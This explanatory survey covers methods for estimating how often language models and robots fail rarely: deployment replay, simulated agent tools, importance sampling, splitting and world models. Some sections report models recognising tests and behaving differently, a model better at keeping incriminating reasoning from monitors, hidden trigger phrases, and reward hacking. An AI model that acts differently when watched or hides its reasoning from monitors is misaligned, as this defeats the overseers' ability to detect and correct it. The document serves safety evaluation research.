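OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, warns that removing personal details from conversations to protect users' privacy may also cause the grader to flag made-up facts where there are none. It calls the whole process "still experimental" and says the estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

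### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, so a low failure rate in a test may not last after release. Replay should reduce this problem because the conversations are real. Williams and colleagues measured test awareness with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model whether each conversation was a test, and they used automated monitors to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and, separately, for any thoughts about how it would be graded or overseen.

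| Measure | Real use | Replay | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Scheming here means secretly working against the developer's intentions, and reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The copies also identified at least 98.9% of ordinary coding and mathematics tests, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations they mistook for tests mostly came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

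Simply telling a model that it is in real use works much less well. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) tried an instruction describing a real deployment, and the models still gave a 15% to 55% probability that they were in a test. Text written in the style of AI researchers raised that probability by 13 to 27 percentage points.

The similar rates for real use and replay are good evidence, but this was an easy case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. An unreleased model continues a predecessor's conversations and might notice that the earlier replies are unlike its own. The monitors also can't detect when a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

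It is also unclear why models mentioned testing less often in replay than in real use. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggests that tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious, and that simple replay contains fewer of them. If so, replay misses some situations in which models may behave differently. Outside researchers could examine such questions with *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well models distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use.

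### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent's next action depends on files, servers and earlier commands as well as on the conversation. Rebuilding all of that is often impossible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the very damage that the test should predict. Williams and colleagues therefore have a second language model write the response that each tool would have given. It has four aids:

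- the original conversation, so that a repeated command gets the same result, including any error
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of earlier commands and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. To measure realism, they showed another model, the judge, the shared beginning of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. A judge that was guessing would choose the simulated ending half the time. The judge chose it in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four.

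A result near 50% means that this judge, a version of GPT-5.4, could not tell the endings apart, though a better judge might. The original conversation also helps less when the new model departs from it, which is where new failures are most likely to occur. Comparing replayed and real misbehaviour rates is a more direct check, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's rates agreed just about within the margin of error.

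OpenAI has used such replays in real releases. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 appeared slightly more misaligned in them than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all of the cases were minor. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation with more than 54,000 Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

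The same document reports that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Those findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. But if a monitor relies on the reasoning to recognise deception, it could be raising fewer flags partly because the reasoning shows less evidence of deception.

### Public conversations and outside checks

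Only developers have recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether others could use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in exchange for free access. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three models. The predicted rates of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

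The accuracy of these predictions depends heavily on the behaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks than for the rest. This is unsurprising because the conversations were old and short. About two thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

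An outside evaluator usually can't see a model's reasoning. Withholding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error in predicting the rate of misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

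The same concern applies to the whole project, because OpenAI supplied the models, the private conversations, the graders and the analysis. However, the team registered its hypotheses publicly, reported the one that failed and corrected two errors that had made its method look better. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeats the 92% figure but doesn't mention the comparison with the previous model's rates. No outside group appears to have published a replication by early October 2026. Repeating the main experiment would require OpenAI's logs, although another developer could try the method on its own logs.

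### One failure in ten million conversations

Like any random test, replay has difficulty detecting rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have a 90% chance of containing none. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 30 million replays. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would average ten such failures daily. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

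Grading also becomes harder. If the grader wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless replies, thirty million replays would produce about 300 false alarms and three real failures. People would have to read all the flagged replies to find the real failures.

Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling, which would replay risky conversations more often and then correct for the bias, but they did not test it. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1 per million conversations, and a classifier marks 1% of conversations as risky, with 90% of the failures occurring in that group. A million replays from the marked group would then produce about nine failures. Multiplying that rate by the group's 1% share gives 0.09 per million for all conversations, close to the true 0.1.

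The developer can find the 1% by running the classifier on its logs, but it is much harder to know whether the failures are in that group. If they are spread evenly over all conversations, a million replays of marked ones will probably produce no failures, just as a million random replays would. A classifier trained on known failures may also miss a new kind, so part of the budget should still go to unmarked conversations.

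The audit for new misbehaviour has had only one success so far. Williams and colleagues say it would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, but they established this after the release, and the behaviour was relatively common. For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations, found no new kind of misbehaviour, and concluded that none occurred more than about three times in 100,000 conversations. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and almost certainly at least ten times. Their conclusion therefore assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten or more times, and one retrospective success isn't enough to establish that.

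### Situations that only a new model creates

Weighting can't correct for conversations that nobody has had yet. Suppose the old model could work on its own for ten minutes and the new one can work for a day. Users had no reason to give the old model a day's work, so no prefix begins with such a task. These tasks have zero probability in the sample, which violates the support condition for importance sampling. The Good-Turing estimate doesn't help, because it estimates the share of unseen situations under the old pattern of use.

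Replaying one reply at a time can also miss problems that build up over several of the new model's own replies, because its fifth reply in a prefix follows four by the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. That is reassuring for ordinary chats when the old and new models are similar, but Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence about a sudden jump in capability.

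A limited early release can supply some of the missing conversations. For its tests of GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, OpenAI took some of the prefixes from employees' use of a nearly finished version of the model. These could include tasks that people tried only because the new model could handle them, although OpenAI's employees may use the model differently from the public.

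## How is a language model's failure rate estimated when ordinary sampling finds no failure?

A replay gives each conversation one new reply, so it seldom shows failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Testers with access to the model can estimate much rarer failures because they can calculate exactly how likely any given reply was. The model builds a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and draws each token at random according to probabilities that the testers can read. Vehicle testers, by contrast, have to get the frequency of an event such as a cyclist swerving from traffic records.

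### Unusual inputs and unusual replies

A failure can be rare because few users send the input that causes it, or because the model seldom gives the bad reply to an ordinary input. For example, suppose two chatbots both fail once in 10,000 replies overall. Chatbot A always fails on one question in 10,000 and never on the rest, while Chatbot B has a one in 10,000 chance of failing each time it answers any question. The table shows the chance that a test of 300 random questions reveals any failure.

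| Test | Chatbot A (unusual input) | Chatbot B (unusual reply) |
|---|---|---|
| One reply to each question | 3% | 3% |
| 10,000 replies to each question | 3% | almost 100% |

Asking each question once will probably make both chatbots look safe. With 10,000 replies to each question, B produces about 300 failures, spread over 63% of the questions. A user who resubmits one question 10,000 times therefore has a 63% chance of getting a failure from B.

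Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. The requests contained no tricks to get around the models' safety training. A separate judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and replies scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

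| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rises from five requests with a single reply to 232 with 10,000 replies. However, the two counts differ in both the number of replies and how the model generated them. The model always chose the most likely next token for the single reply, while the 10,000 replies were random draws. A model that always chooses the most likely token gives the same reply every time, so part of the increase may come from adding randomness rather than from drawing more replies.

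To estimate the overall failure rate in real use, a tester who can sample 3 million replies does better to ask 3 million different questions than to repeat a smaller set, and doing so would reveal failures in both chatbots. Repeating questions helps when the list is short, or when the tester wants to know how dangerous each question is.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict what will happen when a model receives far more queries than anyone tested. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They base the prediction on each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that the query produces the bad behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries may contain no failure and still show that some queries were much more likely than others to cause one.

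They convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous query. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar extremes, says that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. In one of them, the Gumbel shape, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

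ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b, with a below zero

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The most dangerous query in n has a share of about 1/n above it, so −ln n = aψ + b. Solving for ψ and converting back to a probability gives

ln(1/p) = C × n^(1/a), where C = e^(b/a)

Because a is negative, ln(1/p) shrinks as n grows, and p rises toward 1. For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth most dangerous has a probability of 0.0001 and the most dangerous has 0.001. Their values of ln(1/p) are 9.2 and 6.9. The first marks the top hundredth of queries and the second the top thousandth, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies ln(1/p) by 0.75. The forecast probability for the most dangerous query is 0.006 among 10,000 queries and 0.02 among 100,000. If the most dangerous query in the test had a probability of 0.002 and the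 line passed through it, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.06, so the forecast depends heavily on which few queries happened to be in the test.

In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast three quantities for up to 500,000 queries. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

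| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method underestimated this probability in 34% of cases, and the bell curve underestimated it in 72%. A developer who relies on an underestimate may release an unsafe model.

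These experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a keyword within it. That takes a single calculation, but it misses replies that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated 100 to 500 full replies to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. Forecasts of the highest keyword probability were off by a factor of about 1.5, and were right about whether it would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

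The forecasts can also help a tester divide a budget, for example when choosing between many queries written by a cheap model and fewer written by an expensive one. Across 223 such choices, the forecasts identified the option that would find the more dangerous query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. Accuracy rose to 79% when the options differed more than a hundredfold.

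Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. An attacker who changes tactics breaks this assumption. Even when the assumption holds, their method can miss a hidden trigger. If one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that switches the model to harmful behaviour, the ten most dangerous of 1,000 ordinary queries will probably give no sign of it.

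### Drawing replies from an altered copy

Estimating how often each query draws a harmful reply by repeated sampling takes a great many replies. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They sample replies from a proposal distribution, which is a copy of the model altered to make harmful replies more likely. A judge flags the harmful replies, and the tester weights each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

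Suppose the copy writes 1,000 replies to one request, the judge flags half of them, and the average weight of the flagged ones is 1/5,000. The estimated failure rate is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. A test that sampled 1,000 replies from the original would find a failure only about one time in ten.

To avoid a copy whose failures all have tiny weights, Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to compare candidates on a tenth of the requests, then use the best one for every request. Most estimates from 1,000 replies per request agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer replies than random sampling. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, on 20 leading but harmless questions for each, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

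The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. A reference rate of one in 10,000 is based on a single harmful reply, which is compatible with true rates from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The researchers also left out requests that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 samples, although testers need the method most for those requests.

They then used the method to measure how much wording affects the failure rate. Another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and the rewordings were not designed to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure rate was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the rewording that had the highest rate. The failure rate for a single wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model handles the topic.

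To predict the worst of n new wordings, Angell and colleagues use

P(at least one has a failure rate above τ) = 1 − (share of wordings at or below τ)ⁿ

If 99.9% of wordings have a failure rate of at most 1%, the chance that 5,000 new wordings include at least one with a higher rate is 99.3%. The formula predicted the results well when the share was estimated from 30% of the rewordings and tested on the rest. However, a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups, so the result is better evidence about new wordings than about new topics.

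### Failures without examples

Choosing a copy this way requires some examples of the failure, and there may be none if the failure's probability is one in 100 million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* addresses this by adjusting the copy in rounds, guided by a signal that is separate from the definition of failure. For example, if the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the signal might be how close the agent comes to issuing any delete command, which varies even between runs that end safely. The final estimate still counts only real failures.

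A signal that is too broad does little harm, since the tester only wastes runs on harmless deletions. But if the signal misses some way of deleting data, the copy may hardly ever produce that kind of failure, and the estimate will usually be too low. The method also measures how unevenly the weights are spread and keeps the copy closer to the original when a few replies carry most of the weight. As with the pendulum that could fall either way, this check can't detect a kind of failure that never appears in the sample.

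The paper tests the method on 319 events, most of them the appearance of a particular word in a reply of 10 to 50 tokens. These events have little to do with safety, but their probabilities can be calculated precisely. At every step of an ordinary reply, the model assigns some probability to the chosen word. These probabilities are added up until the word appears or the reply ends, and the average total over many replies is the reference value for the probability that the word appears at all. Every reply contributes a small positive number, whereas counting appearances of a rare word would almost always give zero. For the rarest events, with probabilities near one in a billion, the reference values have standard errors of about 1%.

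For words with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 replies of 50 tokens for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value, while random sampling would need 92 million. The saving was still about 950-fold after counting the computation used to prepare the copy. The cross-entropy methods in the same test gave no measurable saving for replies of this length.

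The method saved less computation on more complicated events. Including preparation, the largest reduction was 35-fold for three words in a fixed order and 11-fold for three words in any order. For an event that occurred in one reply in 400, the method took about 60 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, so it makes sense to try ordinary sampling before preparing a copy.

### When the input is the rare part

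*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a model continues random text with a particular unlikely token. The models were very small, with one, two or four layers, and always output the most likely next token, so all the randomness was in the text they received. Wu and Hilton generated eight kinds of random text, such as Python code and Spanish words. To get reference values, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind, while each estimation method could use only 65,536.

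Two of the four methods use importance sampling to favour inputs that make the chosen token more likely. The other two don't search for failing inputs. In the better of these, the researchers record the model's internal activations, the numbers from which it calculates its output, for each random input. They split each set of activations into two parts and combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the chosen token, and it is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

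Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by recombination. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens. A tester estimating the rate of a real failure would have no such probabilities and would have to rely on unadjusted estimates, which could be considerably worse. The known probabilities are also imprecise at the bottom of the range, since a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

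Recombination remains interesting because importance sampling has to find failures before it can weight them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a code that nobody can work back to the input. No search will find an input that produces a particular code, yet the probability of that code is easy to calculate. A model with a secret trigger phrase would be similarly hard to test by search.

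### Copying the most promising partial replies

Splitting also works on text, because a tester can save an unfinished reply and let the model continue it many times. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a version from molecular simulation:

1. Start N replies, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend every reply by a few tokens.
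3. Sort the unfinished replies into groups that seem about equally likely to end badly.
4. Copy or drop replies at random until each group has about the same number, and share the group's total weight equally among them.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the replies are complete, then add up the weights of the harmful ones.

Suppose that of 100 replies under way, 95 have begun as refusals and five seem about to comply. After step 4, each group has 50 replies. The complying replies share a weight of 0.05, so each has 0.001, and the refusals share 0.95, so each has 0.019. If three of the complying replies turn out to be harmful, the estimated failure rate is 3 × 0.001, or 0.3%. With ordinary sampling, only five complying replies would have continued, and the tester would have expected 0.3 harmful replies on average.

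Unlike the splitting methods used for vehicles, this version keeps some replies from every group, so a reply that begins as a refusal and then turns harmful can still appear. One such reply would raise an estimate of 0.3% to 2.2%. As with other splitting methods, poorly chosen groups make the estimate from a single test very unreliable, although the average over many tests is still correct.

Liu and colleagues group unfinished replies by the model's internal activations at first and by the judge's score later, because the score is often uninformative after only a few words. They tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, estimating how often one opening led to a toxic story. The reference rate was one in 81,000. The best of the versions they highlight needed about half as many samples as random sampling for the same precision. Grouping by the judge's score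 alone needed 2.6 times as many as random sampling.

One version's average estimate differed from the reference by 1%, but agreement this close is partly luck because both figures are uncertain. The average combines 40 tests of 14,336 samples each, and results varied so much between tests that its standard error is about 26%. The reference is based on 13 toxic stories and is uncertain by about 28%.

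They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 replies per test and five tests per category. The last column below shows the spread that random sampling would have with the same number of replies, calculated from the variance formula.

| Category | Reference rate | Weighted ensemble | Spread of random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% ± 0.52 | ± 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% ± 0.76 | ± 0.60 |
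| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% ± 0.07 | ± 0.16 |

The method had a clear advantage only for illegal goods, the rarest of the three categories. It came closer to the reference than Angell and colleagues' method in all three, but Liu and colleagues ran that comparison themselves, and five tests is a small sample.

A more distinctive benefit is that old samples can be reused when the definition of harm changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic, which made toxic stories about seven times as common. Using the old samples, the best versions of their method gave rates within 2% of the new reference. Angell and colleagues' method gave a rate 58% too low, because its copy had concentrated on stories that were toxic under the old definition.

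Outside testers usually can't see a model's weights or activations, so they can use only the version that relies on the judge's score alone. It needs just the text, provided the service lets testers continue an unfinished reply. But this version did worse than random sampling on the story model, so a better measure of closeness that works from text alone would be valuable.

Parulekar and Liu proposed a different kind of splitting in July 2026. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method moves a model's activations step by step toward values that produce a chosen rare token. Activations suit splitting because they can change by tiny amounts, while replacing one word in a text may change its whole meaning. A tester would still have to show that real inputs can produce the activations the method reaches.

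### How small a probability has anyone checked?

The methods differ in what they treat as random and in how far anyone has checked them against an independent reference.

| Method | What varies | Access needed | Smallest probability checked | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Query and reply | Token probabilities, or text with many repetitions | About 1 in 100,000 queries | Claude 3 and 3.5 models |
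| Wu and Hilton | Input | Weights | 1 in 1 billion | Models with one to four layers |
| Angell and colleagues | Reply | Weights | 1 in 10,000 | Five small open models |
| *Iterative Unalignment* | Reply | Weights | About 1 in 1 billion | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) |
| Weighted ensemble with activations | Reply | Weights | 1 in 81,000 | Story model, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Weighted ensemble with judge's score only | Reply | Text only | 1 in 81,000 | The same |

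The checks at one in a billion involve particular tokens, which a program can detect without error. For harmful replies, which a judge has to recognise, the checks stop at much higher probabilities. The methods can still produce estimates far below the probabilities that have been checked. Angell and colleagues report a failure rate of five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. Checking that to within 10% would take about 20 trillion ordinary replies, so the figure is best read as meaning that the failure is too rare to measure.

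### When the judge errs more often than the model

Suppose the model's true failure rate is p, the judge catches a share s of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. The measured rate is

r = sp + f(1 − p)

In a hypothetical example, a model fails once in 100,000 replies, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. In a million replies, the judge would flag about nine real failures and 1,000 harmless replies, so the measured failure rate would be about 100 times the true rate. An update that eliminated every failure would lower the measured rate by less than 1%.

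A tester who knows s and f can solve the equation for p, but needs a very precise value of f. To reduce the uncertainty in f to one in 100,000, the size of the failure rate itself, people would have to label about 10 million harmless replies. Reading the 1,009 flagged replies takes much less time, about 34 hours at two minutes each. This removes the false alarms but doesn't recover the failure that the judge missed.

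Judge errors could also affect the finding that 74% of requests eventually draw a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless replies, it would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless replies to a request. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes but don't give an error rate in that discussion.

Their other results, however, suggest a limit on the number of false alarms. For 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, the same judge flagged none of the 10,000 replies sampled per request. If the judge's false-positive rate is the same for every model and request, it can be no higher than about one in 50,000. False alarms alone would then affect at most 18% of Llama's requests, so most of the 74% would be real. But the rate may differ between models, because a judge may misclassify one model's style of refusal more often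 than another's.

Importance sampling doesn't correct these errors by itself, because it estimates how often the judge would flag a reply, including by mistake. It may make them worse if the tester chooses the altered copy by how many flagged replies it produces, since the chosen copy can be one that produces many replies the judge wrongly flags. But importance sampling makes human checking practical. Two people could read all 1,000 replies from an altered copy in about two working days each, whereas ordinary sampling would need millions of replies for the same precision, too many for people to read.

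### From single replies to long agent runs

The importance sampling and splitting results all come from single replies by models that are small by 2026 standards. A coding agent may write tens of thousands of tokens in one task, and importance-sampling weights become unstable over so many steps. Even if each token multiplied the average squared weight by only 1.01, it would reach about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. A usable copy would have to match the original model exactly except at a few critical steps, just as the hostile drivers in Feng and colleagues' highway tests departed from normal driving only at critical moments.

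Angell and colleagues describe how they would extend their method to reasoning models and conversations, but they did not test either extension. For a model that reasons before answering, the weight has to include both the reasoning and the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. For a conversation, the tester needs a second model to play the user, and the estimate is only as realistic as that simulated user.

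Splitting avoids the long product of weights because the original model generates every output. However, each copy of an unfinished agent run needs its own copy of the files, servers and programs that the agent has changed, and the judge has to identify runs that are likely to cause damage hours before it occurs. Forecasting from the riskiest queries needs neither, but it takes many runs of every task. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each, at ten minutes per run, would take nearly two years on one machine, or about a week on 100.

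A more practical test might start from saved moments in real agent runs, such as just before the agent uses a password or deletes a file, and estimate the chance that the next action is harmful. Each action is short enough for the weights to stay stable. Multiplying each chance by how often such moments occur would give the expected number of harmful actions per run. Like replay, this test would miss harm that builds up over several steps.

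## When do results from simulated rare states hold in the real world?

A simulated failure rate holds in real use only if the simulation correctly represents how often each situation occurs, how the physical world looks and behaves, and how other people act. Running more simulations reduces sampling error but doesn't correct mistakes in these inputs.

### Wrong frequencies, wrong physics and wrong behaviour

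Suppose the delivery company believes that 0.1% of trips happen in floods, and has simulated enough floods to measure the robot's 5% failure rate in them almost exactly. Its overall estimate is 6.1 failures per 100,000 trips. If 0.3% of trips actually happen in floods, the true rate is 16.1 per 100,000. No number of simulated runs would reveal the error, because the company chose how many floods to simulate.

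The company can find this error with relatively few trip records because it only has to count floods, not failures. In 10,000 trips, it would expect 30 floods instead of ten. In 1,000 trips, it would expect three instead of one, but there is a 20% chance that it would see no more than one. Once it knows the right share, it can recalculate the failure rate without new simulations. Frequencies can also be wrong within a stratum. If the simulated floods are shallower than real ones, the 5% figure is wrong too, but the company can reweight its stored runs by depth if some of them were deep enough.

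Wrong physics or sensor images are harder to repair. The simulated water may push too weakly against the wheels, or lack the glare that hides the kerb from a real camera. The company then has to correct the simulator and repeat the runs.

A simulator can model the water correctly and still get people's behaviour wrong. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) favours simulated traffic that reacts over replayed traffic that doesn't, but simulated road users can react unrealistically. Suppose the robot hits a cyclist whenever the cyclist fails to brake for it. If simulated cyclists fail to brake 10% of the time and real ones 50%, the simulated collision rate will be a fifth of the real one. Recordings made before the robot's launch may not correct this, because people may treat a robot differently from a human courier.

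If ŵᵢ and p̂ᵢ are the share and failure rate that the tester uses for stratum i, and wᵢ and pᵢ are the real ones, then

simulated rate − real rate = Σ (ŵᵢ − wᵢ)p̂ᵢ + Σ wᵢ(p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)

The sum with ŵᵢ − wᵢ is the effect of wrong frequencies, and the other sum is the combined effect of wrong physics and behaviour. If floods make up 0.3% of trips and the robot really fails in 10% of them, the true rate is 31 per 100,000, 25 more than the company's estimate. Of those 25 failures, 10 come from the wrong frequencies and 15 from the wrong failure rate in floods.

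The errors can also cancel out, as they can in OpenAI's replays of conversations. If floods were three times as common as the company thought but a third as dangerous, its total would be correct by luck, and it would be wrong in any city with a different climate.

### World models in poorly covered states

A world model learns how the world behaves from recordings, so it may be least accurate in the rare states that a tester most wants to simulate. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied this with 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, moving objects with a robot arm and playing arcade games. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks. A conventional simulator runs each task, so they could compare the model's predictions with the correct outcomes.

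They describe three kinds of error:

- The model misrepresents what it sees. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the robot and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- The model ignores the action, so the video looks plausible but would be much the same whatever the robot did.
- The predicted events become impossible. In the game Pong, for example, a ball that has gone out may jump back into play.

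Ignoring the action is especially damaging in a safety test, because a careful driving system and a reckless one would get similar results.

Hansen and Wang propose three measurements that predict such errors without using the correct outcome. The first is how much the model's internal code for a prediction changes when it is converted into an image and back. The second is how much a prediction is still changing in the later steps of its generation. The third is how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise. Busy scenes raise all three measurements, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of movement in the task.

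On 9,000 short sequences that the model had not trained on, each measurement had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the size of the error. That would make the measurements useful for deciding which simulated runs to distrust. However, the sequences came from all 200 tasks, so some of the correlation may come from some tasks being harder than others. The robot company would need the measurements to distinguish good flood simulations from bad ones.

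There is less evidence on coverage within a task. In maps of four tasks, one of the error predictors is highest near the edges of the region that the training data covers, but the maps don't show the error itself. Predictions can also agree with each other and still be wrong, as when a driving model trained on almost no crashes predicts a safe outcome every time.

One proposed remedy is to rebalance the training data. The 20 largest tasks made up 26% of all video frames, and the 20 smallest only 0.7%. Hansen and Wang trained the model further while sampling every task equally often, which reduced the squared error of its images by about 18% on familiar tasks. The extra training didn't help on ten unseen tasks, where the model's squared error remained about 18 times that of repeating the last frame.

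For unseen tasks, the model needed new data. Hansen and Wang used it to simulate several courses of action and then carried out, in the actual task, the one with the largest predicted error. They collected 50 runs per task this way and compared them with 50 runs from other sources. The table gives image accuracy in decibels relative to repeating the last frame. A gain of 3 decibels halves the squared error. The planning score measures how well a program performs the task when it uses the world model to choose actions.

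| Source of the 50 runs | Image accuracy (dB) | Planning score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No new runs | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.23 |
| Largest predicted error | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.36 |
| Human players | +3.9 | 0.36 |

Most of the gain in image accuracy came from having varied data of any kind, since random actions did nearly as well as targeted ones. Targeting helped more with planning, but each score averages only three attempts per task. Hansen and Wang caution that the results may not hold for larger models or real robots with noisy sensors.

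*MEND* (2026) checks individual patches of a predicted scene for errors and moves the suspicious ones toward states it classifies as valid. If the method learned what is valid from data with few floods, it might treat fast-moving water as an error and remove it, which could make a safety test worse.

In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add that a world model is useful evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of the system under test and covers the relevant conditions. For example, if a robot and its simulator both learned from recordings of only shallow puddles, the robot will drive into deep water and the simulator will wrongly show it getting across.

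### How well do world models reproduce real results?

In *PiL-World*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) compared a world model with a real two-armed robot. Both started from the same images and used the same control policy. The simulated runs were closed-loop, with the policy choosing each short series of actions based on the images the model had just generated. Each task had 40 to 60 test cases. They also used Ctrl-World, an earlier world model, for comparison.

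| Task | Real success | PiL-World | Ctrl-World | Share of PiL-World run before the first obvious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cubes | 83.3% | 68.3% | 11.5% | 83% |
| Stacking bowls | 96.7% | 92.5% | 24.1% | 84% |
| Stacking blocks | 50.0% | 33.3% | 4.9% | 43% |

PiL-World's success rates differ from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 63 for Ctrl-World. Training on failed attempts as well as successful ones may have contributed to this improvement. But a small gap in success rates can be a large relative error in the failure rate. For stacking bowls, the gap is 4.2 points, and the simulated failure rate of 7.5% is more than twice the real rate of 3.3%. For stacking blocks, the average run contained an obvious error before it was half finished, so many of the verdicts of success or failure depended on simulated events that were wrong.

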